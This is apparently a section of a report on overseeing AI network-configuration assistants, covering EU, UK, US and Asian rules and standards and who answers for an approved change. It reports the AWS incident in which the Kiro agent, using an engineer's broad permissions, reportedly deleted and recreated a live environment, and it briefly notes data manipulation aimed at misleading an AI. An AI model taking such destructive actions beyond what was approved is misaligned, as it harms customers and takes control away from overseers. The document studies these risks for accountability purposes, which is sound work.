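For assistants built on language models, much depends on what counts as a significant change. A supplier might replace the underlying model twice a year without changing the interface, and the Omnibus doesn't cover this case. Suppliers have an obvious incentive to treat the replacement as a mere software update, but that would be hard to justify because a new model can change which errors the assistant makes.

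### Whether a configuration assistant is high-risk

Annex III covers AI systems intended as "safety components" in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure. On 19 May 2026, the European Commission published its interpretation of this and other categories in *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026).

McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a law firm's briefing, lists three conditions from the draft, all of which a system must meet to be high-risk. The system must be intended as a safety component. It must be used to manage and operate critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The organisation using it must also be a designated "critical entity" under the EU's Critical Entities Resilience Directive, under which governments identify the organisations that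 provide essential services. The same software can therefore be high-risk at one company and not at another.

The draft defines a safety component narrowly, as one that directly protects the physical integrity of the infrastructure. It might do this by detecting a situation that could lead directly to physical harm, or by limiting the harm once it happens. Software used only for cybersecurity doesn't qualify. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page gives these examples for digital infrastructure. The right-hand column adds the nearest kind of network assistant.

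| Commission's example | Draft classification | Nearest network assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Fire alarm control in a cloud computing centre | High-risk | None |
| Managing trouble tickets | Not high-risk | One that sorts fault reports |
| AI-based interaction with a technical guide for network maintenance | Not high-risk | An advisory chatbot |
| Optimising the network and adapting it to customers' needs | Not high-risk | One that tunes antennas |
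| Predicting network load | Not high-risk | One that forecasts congestion |

The examples don't include an assistant that writes live configuration, so its classification has to be inferred. The hotel's assistant seems clearly outside the high-risk category, because it doesn't protect equipment from physical damage and neither the hotel nor its maintenance company is likely to be a critical entity. A national telecom operator may well be a critical entity, but an assistant that edits its routers is probably not high-risk under the draft's test either, because its purpose is to change how traffic flows and a bad route doesn't physically damage a router.

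Some of the Commission's own reasoning supports the opposite conclusion. It excludes a system that warns a grid control centre of coming outages, partly because the system doesn't act by itself and a false warning causes no outage. An assistant that can apply its own changes can act by itself, and a wrong change could cause an outage.

The Omnibus, which the EU adopted after the draft came out, defines a safety component as one that fulfils a safety function or whose failure or malfunction endangers the health and safety of persons or property. AI systems used solely for non-safety aspects of tasks such as automation or performance optimisation don't qualify unless their failure would endanger health and safety. During the Rogers outage, many people could not reach 9-1-1, so a lawyer could argue that an assistant able to delete the filter that protected Rogers's core is a safety component.

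The draft has examples that support both sides of that argument. It treats a system that controls traffic lights as high-risk, and lists delayed ambulances among the dangers of a malfunction. But it excludes a system that forecasts imbalances in the electricity grid because the link to potential harm isn't direct, even though a malfunction could affect the power supply. An outage that prevents emergency calls looks more like the grid example, since the harm comes from losing a service that people depend on. The Omnibus's stated aim of narrowing the category also points towards exclusion. The case for exclusion is weakest for an assistant that can change the core of a national network without approval. An operator that uses one should record why it thinks the assistant falls outside the high-risk category.

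An assistant used in another industry could also come closer to being classed as high-risk. Suppose an electricity company uses one to configure the network that carries shutdown commands to its substations. The draft classes a system as high-risk if it detects anomalies in grid data to support decisions on grid stability or shutdown. The assistant does a different job, but its mistakes could block shutdown commands.

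A second route to high-risk status covers AI in regulated products, from 2 August 2028. The Omnibus largely closes this route for AI built into mobile base stations, which might otherwise have qualified because they are radio equipment. If a product needs an outside assessment only because of risks that don't affect health and safety, such as radio interference, that assessment doesn't make the AI inside it high-risk.

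The Commission extended its consultation to 23 July 2026 and plans to adopt final guidelines by the end of the year, according to Secure Privacy, a compliance software company. As of early December, it does not appear to have done so. The final guidelines won't be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but national authorities are likely to follow the Commission, according to Addleshaw Goddard, a law firm.

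Whether a system is high-risk depends on its purpose, so a network assistant doesn't become high-risk just because nobody approves its changes. If the draft's approach is kept, Article 14 will apply to a fire alarm controller in a data centre but not to a system that retunes thousands of antennas without human approval.

Some lighter duties apply regardless of classification. Providers and deployers must help their staff develop AI literacy, although the Omnibus removed any need to guarantee a particular level. Since August 2026, users must also know when they are interacting with an AI system, so the hotel manager should not be left thinking a technician is answering her request.

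### EU network security law

For most operators, the main binding rules now concern cybersecurity. The EU's NIS2 Directive of 2022, which takes effect through each country's own law, requires medium-sized and large organisations in many sectors to manage the risks to their networks and information systems. It also covers providers of public telecom networks, whatever their size. Organisations must take "appropriate and proportionate" measures for things such as access control, backups and the secure maintenance of systems, and senior management must approve those measures and oversee how staff carry them out.

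The NIS2 directive doesn't describe how to review a router change. Implementing Regulation 2024/2690, which the Commission adopted in October 2024, contains much more specific rules. They apply directly, but only to certain digital businesses, including cloud and data centre providers, content delivery networks, domain-name services and managed service providers. Telecom operators are not listed as such, so a national phone company must follow its country's version of NIS2, and the more specific rules apply to it only if it also runs a listed service, such as cloud hosting.

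The hotel's maintenance company may be covered even though the hotel is not. NIS2 defines a managed service provider broadly enough to include a business that maintains other organisations' networks, on site or remotely. The regulation probably applies to the company if it is at least medium-sized, which generally means having at least 50 employees, or more than €10 million in both annual turnover and balance sheet total.

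The regulation's change-management rule covers configuration changes as well as new software and hardware. The company has to document each change and, depending on its risk assessment, test the change and assess its potential impact before making it. If an emergency prevents this, the company must record the result of the change and explain why it couldn't follow the procedure. The regulation makes no exception for changes that an AI assistant writes, so the assistant having made a change automatically would not excuse a missing test.

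The same rule doesn't require a person to approve each change. An operator could let software test and apply routine changes by itself, as long as the operator keeps the records and has a risk assessment that supports this. For the hotel's access rule, compliance would depend on whether anybody assessed what guests might lose. A good automatic test of the login page would meet that requirement, and clicking "approve" could not replace the test.

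The risk assessment is therefore very important, because an operator that rated changes as Rogers did could follow its own procedure exactly and still skip a crucial test. A regulator would then have to object to how the operator assessed the risk.

### The UK's two-person rule

The UK's Electronic Communications (Security Measures) Regulations 2022 apply to public telecom providers. Before a provider makes a significant or manual change to a "security critical function", one authorised person must propose the change and another responsible person must approve it. A function is security critical if its operation is likely to have a material effect on the whole network or a substantial part of it. Deleting a filter that protects the core would almost certainly qualify.

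The regulations predate today's assistants, but on a natural reading they don't let an assistant fill the role of proposer, because it is not a person. The common arrangement in which an assistant proposes a change and one engineer approves it would then not be enough for a significant change to a critical function. An engineer would have to adopt the assistant's proposal as her own, and a colleague would have to approve it.

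The rule allows automation elsewhere. A small antenna adjustment that software makes by itself is not manual and is probably not significant. The rule is less clear when two people approve limits in advance and the system then makes thousands of changes within them. Each change might be minor while their combined effect is large. An operator could reasonably treat the permission as the significant change, but the wording does not settle the question.

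The UK's rule also doesn't require either person to read the change carefully. If the proposer copies the assistant's commands and the approver reads only the assistant's summary, both have met its literal requirements. The rule does prevent one engineer from deleting a core filter alone. The regulations also require people with security permissions to have an appropriate understanding of how the network operates, which gives a regulator some grounds to object to an approver who doesn't understand it at all.

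The government's Telecommunications Security Code of Practice, issued in December 2022, explains how larger providers can meet these duties and goes into far more detail on matters such as administrators' accounts and logging. The code is guidance, so a provider that departs from it isn't automatically breaking the law. But Ofcom, the regulator, takes the code into account and can ask the provider to explain the departure. Neither the code nor the regulations apply to the hotel's private Wi-Fi.

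### Advice to the US regulator

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecoms regulator, asked an advisory council to examine AI in networks. According to the FCC's *CSRIC IX Tasks and Working Groups* (2024), the council had never before looked at the security risks of AI. The FCC asked it for three reports, on the threats AI poses to networks, good practice in using it, and its use in public safety networks.

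The council considered the first report in June 2025. *FCC security advisory group recommends best practices for integrating AI* (Friedman, 2025) describes a review of how telecom companies use AI, with recommended practices. According to the report, AI can help protect networks but also gives attackers new targets, including the training data and the models themselves. FCC chairman Brendan Carr also stressed the threat from attackers who use AI to exploit network weaknesses (*AI Emerging as a Top Priority for FCC and Broader Trump Administration*, Communications Daily, 2025).

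The warning about data is the most relevant to someone who reviews an assistant's changes. The FCC's assignment gives the example of an attacker who manipulates the data an AI system relies on to make the system produce false results. An altered inventory could mislead both the hotel's assistant and the engineer who checks its rule, so the inventory needs as much protection as the router.

The council was due to vote on its report on public safety networks at its last meeting, on 24 March 2026, according to a notice from the FCC (2026). At the same meeting, it considered a report on 6G, the next generation of mobile networks. Broadband Breakfast's *6G Could Introduce New Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities, Report Finds* (2026) says the council named growing reliance on AI among the risks to security and reliability.

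The council's recommendations don't bind American operators unless the FCC turns them into rules. They also emphasize attackers, which makes them only a partial guide to oversight, because a misunderstanding of "guest network" can do harm without any attacker.

### South Korea and Singapore

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires human supervision of "high-impact" AI. Its list of high-impact fields includes energy, drinking water and transport but not telecom networks, although the government can add fields by decree. For now, an ordinary network assistant seems to fall outside this requirement, much as it does under the EU's draft.

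Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, also from January 2026, is voluntary and covers agents in any industry. It is closer to a network operator's everyday problems than either law. It advises organisations to limit what an agent can do, to decide when a person must approve its actions, particularly high-stakes or irreversible ones, and to check over time that human oversight still works. An operator could apply this by requiring approval before an assistant deletes a core filter, and by planting faults to test whether its approvers catch them.

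### Formal standards and their status

A law that requires "effective" oversight leaves suppliers unsure how much is enough. To help, the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are drafting prEN 18229-1, a standard on logging, transparency and human oversight. Following such a standard is voluntary. Suppliers that follow it are presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers, but only once the standard is finished and the Commission has listed it in the EU's Official Journal. The draft is one of the delayed standards that led to the postponement to December 2027.

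ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023, is already in use. It describes a management system for AI, meaning the policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and internal audits through which an organisation controls its AI. An outside auditor can certify that an organisation meets the standard. A certificate would show that the maintenance company has a procedure for overseeing its assistant and reviews it regularly. It wouldn't show that the engineer catches bad rules, though a buyer could easily assume that it does.

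Two other ISO/IEC documents deal more directly with control. ISO/IEC TS 8200, a technical specification from 2024, covers how to design automated AI systems so that a person or another system can take over. It also addresses the state the system is in at the handover, which is the difficulty when someone stops an assistant halfway through a change. ISO/IEC 42105 is a project to write guidance on human oversight. Such guidance makes recommendations, so a supplier could not fail a certification audit by departing from it.

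In the US, NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (2023) is voluntary. It recommends that organisations define, assess and document their processes for human oversight, and assign responsibility for switching off a system that behaves in unintended ways. NIST's accompanying playbook suggests regularly assessing how the system performs and checking whether the chosen metrics fit its goals, which would show that "100% human-approved" is a weak metric.

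### Capability, person, process or result

These texts differ in what they treat as oversight, as well as in their legal force.

| Text | Legal force | What it mainly requires or recommends |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | Binding for high-risk systems in Annex III from 2 December 2027 | A capability: people can understand, override and stop the system |
| AI Act, Article 26 | Same | Assigned people with competence, training, authority and support |
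| EU Implementing Regulation 2024/2690 | Binding on the digital businesses it lists | A process: document, test and assess changes |
| UK security regulations | Binding on public telecom providers | Two people for significant or manual changes to critical functions |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Voluntary, with certification | A process for managing AI |
| NIST's framework | Voluntary | A process, with regular assessment |
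| Singapore's framework | Voluntary advice | Approval points, and checks that oversight still works |

None of these laws or standards sets a required result, such as the share of harmful changes that a reviewer must catch. Article 14 of the EU AI Act comes closest, because a system that people can't "effectively" oversee would fail it, but it gives no number. A single figure for all networks would make little sense, since some missed changes do far more harm than others.

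An operator can fill this gap in its contract with the supplier. McCann FitzGerald notes that critical entities may use their procurement documents to require compliance with the high-risk rules, without revealing that they are critical. An operator whose assistant is outside the Act could likewise ask for Article 14's controls. Before paying for the licence, it could also run a test that the Act doesn't contain, in which its own engineers use the product on a copy of its network with faults planted among the changes.

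## Who answers for an approved change

Suppose the hotel's assistant proposes the broad deny at 3 a.m., with the summary "blocks guests from the payment servers". The engineer has forty requests waiting and approves this one after eight seconds. By breakfast, no new guest can get online. The engineer's name is in the log, so the maintenance company may conclude she is responsible.

That conclusion mixes up the question of who approved the change, which has an obvious answer here, with two that don't: who could have prevented the harm, and who has to explain it and put it right.

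| Party | Approved the change? | Could have prevented the harm? | Has to explain or repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | Yes | Hardly, with eight seconds and a summary | What she saw and why she approved it |
| Her manager | No, but set her workload and the assistant's permissions | Yes, by sending her fewer requests | Why one person had forty requests at 3 a.m. |
| Maintenance company | Only through the engineer | Yes, by paying for an automatic test of the login page | The outage, to the hotel, and the network itself |
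| Supplier of the assistant | No | Yes, by showing which services the rule would block | How the product came to write that rule and that summary |

The company has to restore the guest Wi-Fi even if nobody there made a mistake, because the hotel pays it to run the network. Who pays for the damage depends on contracts and local law.

Sometimes the table doesn't list the person who could most easily have prevented the harm. If the narrow deny rule cuts off the pool bar's card reader, that person is whoever connected the reader to the guest network without telling anyone.

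### The Amazon outage of December 2025

In February 2026, the Financial Times reported that Kiro, an AI coding agent that can act on an engineer's behalf, had caused an outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises the report, which relied on four people familiar with the matter. In mid-December, engineers let Kiro make changes to a system that customers use. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours.

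According to the Financial Times, AWS treated its AI tools as extensions of the engineers who used them and gave the tools the same permissions. Changes like this normally needed a second person's approval, but these engineers could proceed without it. Gizmodo adds that the engineer working with Kiro had broader permissions than lower-ranking staff. The Financial Times also reported a second outage involving another AWS AI tool, Amazon Q Developer. A senior AWS employee called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

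In a published rebuttal, Amazon blamed "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said the interruption affected one service, Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending, in one region, and that no customer had contacted the company about it. It called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false".

The Decoder also quotes Amazon as saying that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected" and that Kiro asks for authorisation by default before it acts. Amazon considered it a coincidence that AI tools were involved, saying that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. AWS later introduced staff training and mandatory peer review for access to production systems, the live systems that customers rely on.

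Kiro was working on cloud software rather than a router, but an assistant using a network engineer's login would raise the same questions.

### Where each account puts the responsibility

If the Financial Times is right, probably no one approved the deletion. The engineers approved giving Kiro a task, and Kiro picked the method. In that case, the people who could have prevented the harm were mainly those who let an agent inherit an engineer's permissions and change a live system without a second approval. According to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, managers had also set a goal of 80% weekly use of the tool and tracked adoption closely. A manager who sets such a target takes on some responsibility for checking that the permissions are safe for that level of use.

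Amazon's account doesn't necessarily blame the engineer, though it can read that way. A misconfigured role is a mistake in setting permissions, and Amazon's statement doesn't identify who made it. If an administrator gave the engineer too much access, the engineer may not have known that Kiro could delete the environment. If the engineer set up the role or switched off Kiro's requests for authorisation, they bear more of the responsibility. Even then, AWS would have to explain why one person could remove the safeguard alone.

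The two accounts agree that the engineer was using Kiro with overly broad permissions and that AWS tightened its controls afterwards. They differ on whether it mattered that an AI agent was involved.

Amazon is right that a person with the same role could have deleted the same environment by hand, but that doesn't make it equally likely. An engineer who asks an agent to fix a fault may find out that it deleted a live environment only when customers do, while someone deleting it by hand would know what they were doing. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. However, it sells Kiro as well as using it, so blaming access controls protects its product. The newspaper's sources were anonymous, which makes it hard for outsiders to judge how much they knew.

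The argument resumed in March, this time about Amazon's online shop. Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026) describes a briefing note, seen by the Financial Times, for a meeting about a series of outages. The note listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors and said that safeguards for some new uses of AI were "not yet fully established". According to Fortune (2026), CNBC reported that the reference to AI had been deleted from the note before the meeting. Amazon said that only one of the incidents had involved AI and that AI was not the cause. The company said its systems had allowed a user error "to have broader impact than it should have".

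This last explanation is better than "user error" alone, because people will always make errors and the company decides how far an error can spread.

### The nearest human takes the blame

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that when an automated system fails, the person working with it can take the blame despite having had little control over it, which protects the technology's reputation. The title refers to the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the people inside.

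One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators made the accident worse by shutting off pumps that were cooling the reactor. But they had no direct reading of the cooling water level in the steam generator, and a tank they used as a guide misled them by staying full. Nothing in the control room showed that a worker had left important valves closed two days earlier. Managers had known for weeks about the clogging that set off the accident but had kept the reactor running. Early headlines still blamed "human error", which, as Elish points out, usually means the operator's error rather than the designer's.

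The pilots in her account of Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 and killed 228 people, were closer to the approver's position. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, and the autopilot handed control to the pilots, who misread the situation and stalled the aircraft. Airbus knew these sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, but not yet on this plane. Under the certification rules, an autopilot is working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over, so if the handover then goes wrong, only the pilot can have failed.

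An approval screen can have the same effect. The supplier of the hotel's assistant could say that its product worked as designed because it asked before acting. When the request for approval is meant to be the safeguard, any harm that follows looks like the engineer's failure, even though nobody could have found the login page in eight seconds.

Elish also describes a case in which the operators escaped blame. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses. The public heard about the overdoses nearly two years after the first one, by which time investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer. She concludes that people are most likely to blame the operator in the immediate aftermath of a well-publicised accident. As a precaution, a network operator could describe the effects of an outage at once but wait for the investigation before attributing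 the outage to a person.

Two famous accidents can't show how often this happens, and Elish is writing about public blame rather than legal liability. She accepts that it is reasonable to hold humans accountable, since a machine can't be held to account in the same way, and she doesn't claim that operators are never at fault. She objects that people tend to blame the nearest human and look no further.

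### Tracing responsibility back

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) start from the worry that nobody would be responsible for what autonomous weapons did. They argue that people have meaningful control over a system only if it meets two conditions. The first, tracking, is that the system responds to the relevant facts and the relevant human reasons. The second, tracing, is that the outcome can be traced back to at least one human involved in designing or operating the system.

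The standard example of tracing is a drunk driver. He may be too drunk to control the car when it crashes, but he is responsible because he chose to drink knowing that he would drive. If someone had secretly drugged his tea, responsibility would trace back to that person.

A pilot's case is more complicated, because the pilot has to rely on engineers, inspectors and mechanics. Modern aircraft have systems that steer them away from a collision, and a pilot may have only a split second to decide whether to override one. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that the pilot has a duty to check beforehand whether the system will let them do what they ought to do. A pilot who could have checked and didn't may be responsible for the result. If the fault lay in the design or maintenance, and the pilot could not have known, the responsibility lies with the people who did that work. Designers also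 have a duty to make it feasible for pilots to check.

For the hotel's engineer, the important decisions came before 3 a.m. There are several possibilities:

- She knew for months that she couldn't read the requests properly and told nobody. Some of the responsibility is hers, for keeping quiet rather than for the eight seconds.
- She told her manager, who changed nothing. Most of it then goes to the manager, and to the company if the manager had asked for more staff and been refused.
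- The screen hid what the rule would block, and nobody outside the supplier could have discovered this by testing it. The responsibility goes back to the supplier.

The tracing condition can hurt the approver, but it can also help her, because it gives her a reason to object in writing when her job becomes impossible and gives her manager a reason to answer.

The condition requires more than a name in the log. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that a person "in the loop" doesn't have control if they lack the information or options to influence the process, or can't appreciate what the system is capable of. If tracing leads only to an engineer who was in that position, the company hasn't found anyone who was in control.

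### The case for a named approver

Tracing responsibility can spread it so thinly that nobody feels it. Elish cites the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's "problem of many hands", in which the number of people involved hides what each one did. After the hotel's outage, the engineer could blame the screen, the supplier could blame the permissions, and the manager could blame the supplier's sales pitch. All of them might be partly right, but the next broad deny rule would still go through.

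Supporters of a named approver reply that somebody has to be responsible for the decision. An engineer who signs a change with her own name may read it more carefully than one who approves it from a shared account, and investigators know whom to ask afterwards. Amazon seems to agree, since it responded to its outages by requiring peer review and, according to Ars Technica, sign-off by senior engineers for AI-assisted changes.

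The testers in Anthropic's experiment knew that someone was evaluating them, and they still approved most of the dangerous commands. Recording an engineer's name on an approval doesn't give her more time to review the change.

A sensible compromise is to name other people as well as the approver. For each type of change, the company could record who granted the assistant its permissions, who decided how many requests one engineer should handle, and who must repair any damage. A manager who is on record as setting the workload at forty requests per shift has the same reason to decide carefully as the engineer who approves a change. Naming the approver is fair only if she has enough time to decide and can reject or defer a change without penalty.

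### A record from which to reconstruct the decision

To settle who answers for a change, the audit record has to let someone who wasn't there work out what the engineer knew and what she could have done. An entry such as "approved, 03:07" doesn't contain enough information for that. A good test is to give the record to an engineer from another team and ask whether a careful person in the approver's place would have noticed that guests were about to lose the login page.

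Cui and colleagues take audit records seriously in the text of their draft, but the data model in its appendix lacks the "defer" option and much else. The table compares the text and the data model with what an investigator would need for the hotel.

| What an investigator needs | Hotel example | Draft's text | Data model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input context | The manager's request; an inventory last updated in March | Required | No field |
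| Model and instructions | Model version and prompt | Required for the model, expected for the prompt | No field |
| Proposed commands and confidence score | The broad deny, scored 95 | Required | Included |
| Risk level and type of operation | "Low"; edit to an access list | Required | No field for either |
| Results of automatic checks | Syntax passed; nobody tested the login page | Listed as needed | No field |
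| What the approver was shown | A one-line summary, open for eight seconds | Not mentioned | No field |
| Approver's identity | The engineer's own account | Missing from its list of contents | One optional name |
| Decision | Approve | Approve, reject, modify or defer | Approve, reject or modify |
| Commands actually executed | The broad deny, at 03:08 | Required | No field |
| Later harm and repair | Guests offline until 08:40 | Not mentioned | No field |

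The missing "defer" matters for responsibility. If the engineer postpones a change because she wants to call the hotel, software built on this model has to record her decision as something else or leave it out. A colleague might then approve the change in the morning without learning that she had doubts.

The model can store the commands as the approver edited them, but the router may have executed something different. If the router rejects a line and the assistant rewrites it, the record would contain only the version she approved, and she would appear to have approved the commands that ran.

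It also has room for only one human action, so the record of a change that needed two approvers would have to omit one of them, as well as any earlier rejection. Every field is optional, so an empty record would be valid.

A developer could add fields or use the task number to link the record to other logs, but the data model should include the fields that the text requires and make them mandatory.

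Even the text leaves out what the approver was shown, the most important omission when deciding whether she is to blame. If the system had the inventory's date and the full list of blocked addresses but her screen showed neither, a record of everything the system had would make her look careless. The company should save the screen as she saw it, which details she opened, how long she had the request open and how many others were waiting. It should also save the permissions in force at the time and the name of whoever granted them. With that information, investigators could settle what remains unclear about the Amazon outage, including whether Kiro asked before deleting anything.

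Investigators can't count on reproducing the assistant's output by running it again. The supplier may have replaced the model, and even the same model can give a different answer to the same prompt, so the record has to contain the original output. It should also include the assistant's explanation as evidence of what the engineer read, though the explanation is not reliable evidence of why the model wrote the rule.

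Separate software should write the record, and neither the assistant nor the company's managers should be able to alter it. The ledger in *Guarded Commits*, which the system can add to but not rewrite, would work well. If somebody later removed a cause from the incident report, as reportedly happened with a reference to AI at Amazon, the ledger would still contain both versions.

A record this detailed creates security and privacy problems. Configurations contain passwords and reveal how to attack a network, so Cui and colleagues want such data protected in audit records. Recording how long each engineer looks at a screen is also workplace surveillance. The company could restrict these details to investigations and planned tests of the approval process.

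### TM Forum's survey and certificate

Few telecom operators appear to have evidence of this kind. TM Forum and IBM's research institute surveyed AI decision-makers at 130 operators. Newman's *Why trust and assurance are key to AI success* reports that 72% were confident their AI was trustworthy, but only 14% of all the operators, about 18, could produce evidence that an outsider could review.

Newman, TM Forum's chief analyst, distinguishes governance, which sets the rules, from assurance, which requires evidence that people and systems follow them. The survey suggested that operators' governance was keeping pace with their deployment of AI, although the researchers had suspected otherwise. Operators lacked assurance. The hotel's maintenance company would be in the same position if it had a good written policy on approvals but no way to reconstruct an approval.

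TM Forum (2026) announced the result as "only 14% can prove it", which goes a little further than the survey question about outside review. The survey covers operators' AI in general rather than network assistants, and a lack of evidence doesn't mean the AI is unsafe. TM Forum also has an interest in the finding, because it now offers a remedy.

In October 2026, TM Forum announced a Trustworthy AI Governance Certification, developed with Accenture. TelecomTV's *Autonomous networks are one thing* reports that ten telecom companies are founding members and that ServiceNow and AWS support the scheme. The certification covers policy, people, process and platform controls, and operators will have to produce evidence of how they apply the controls and how well the controls work. Guy Lupo, who leads this work at TM Forum, told TelecomTV that an operator can be "at Level 4 autonomy, but not trusted".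 He also warned that logs may not be enough, because operators must be able to reconstruct decisions.

The scheme is new, and Telecompaper's *TM Forum to offer AI trust certification in partnership with Accenture* describes the certification as a future result of a multi-year collaboration. According to TelecomTV's *What's up with… TM Forum, Etisalat, telco capex*, it is meant to measure an operator's maturity, workforce readiness and "operational accountability". If assessors check the evidence thoroughly, a certificate would show that the operator has rules for its AI, has assigned people to apply them, and can document what they do. That would be a real improvement for most operators in the survey.

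It would not show that the engineer on duty catches bad changes, and neither does certification under ISO/IEC 42001. It also might no longer be accurate after the supplier replaces the model. Since Accenture sells automation services to the same operators, buyers should ask who does the assessments and whether that firm also advises the applicant.

Certification could make the approver's position worse. If the assistant and the company's procedures are both certified, she may seem to be the only possible point of failure, as the pilots of Flight 447 seemed to be. Assessors could guard against this by also examining the approver's working conditions. They could pick 20 approved changes at random, including some from night shifts, and ask the company to reconstruct what each approver saw, how long she had to decide and what would have happened if she had said no.
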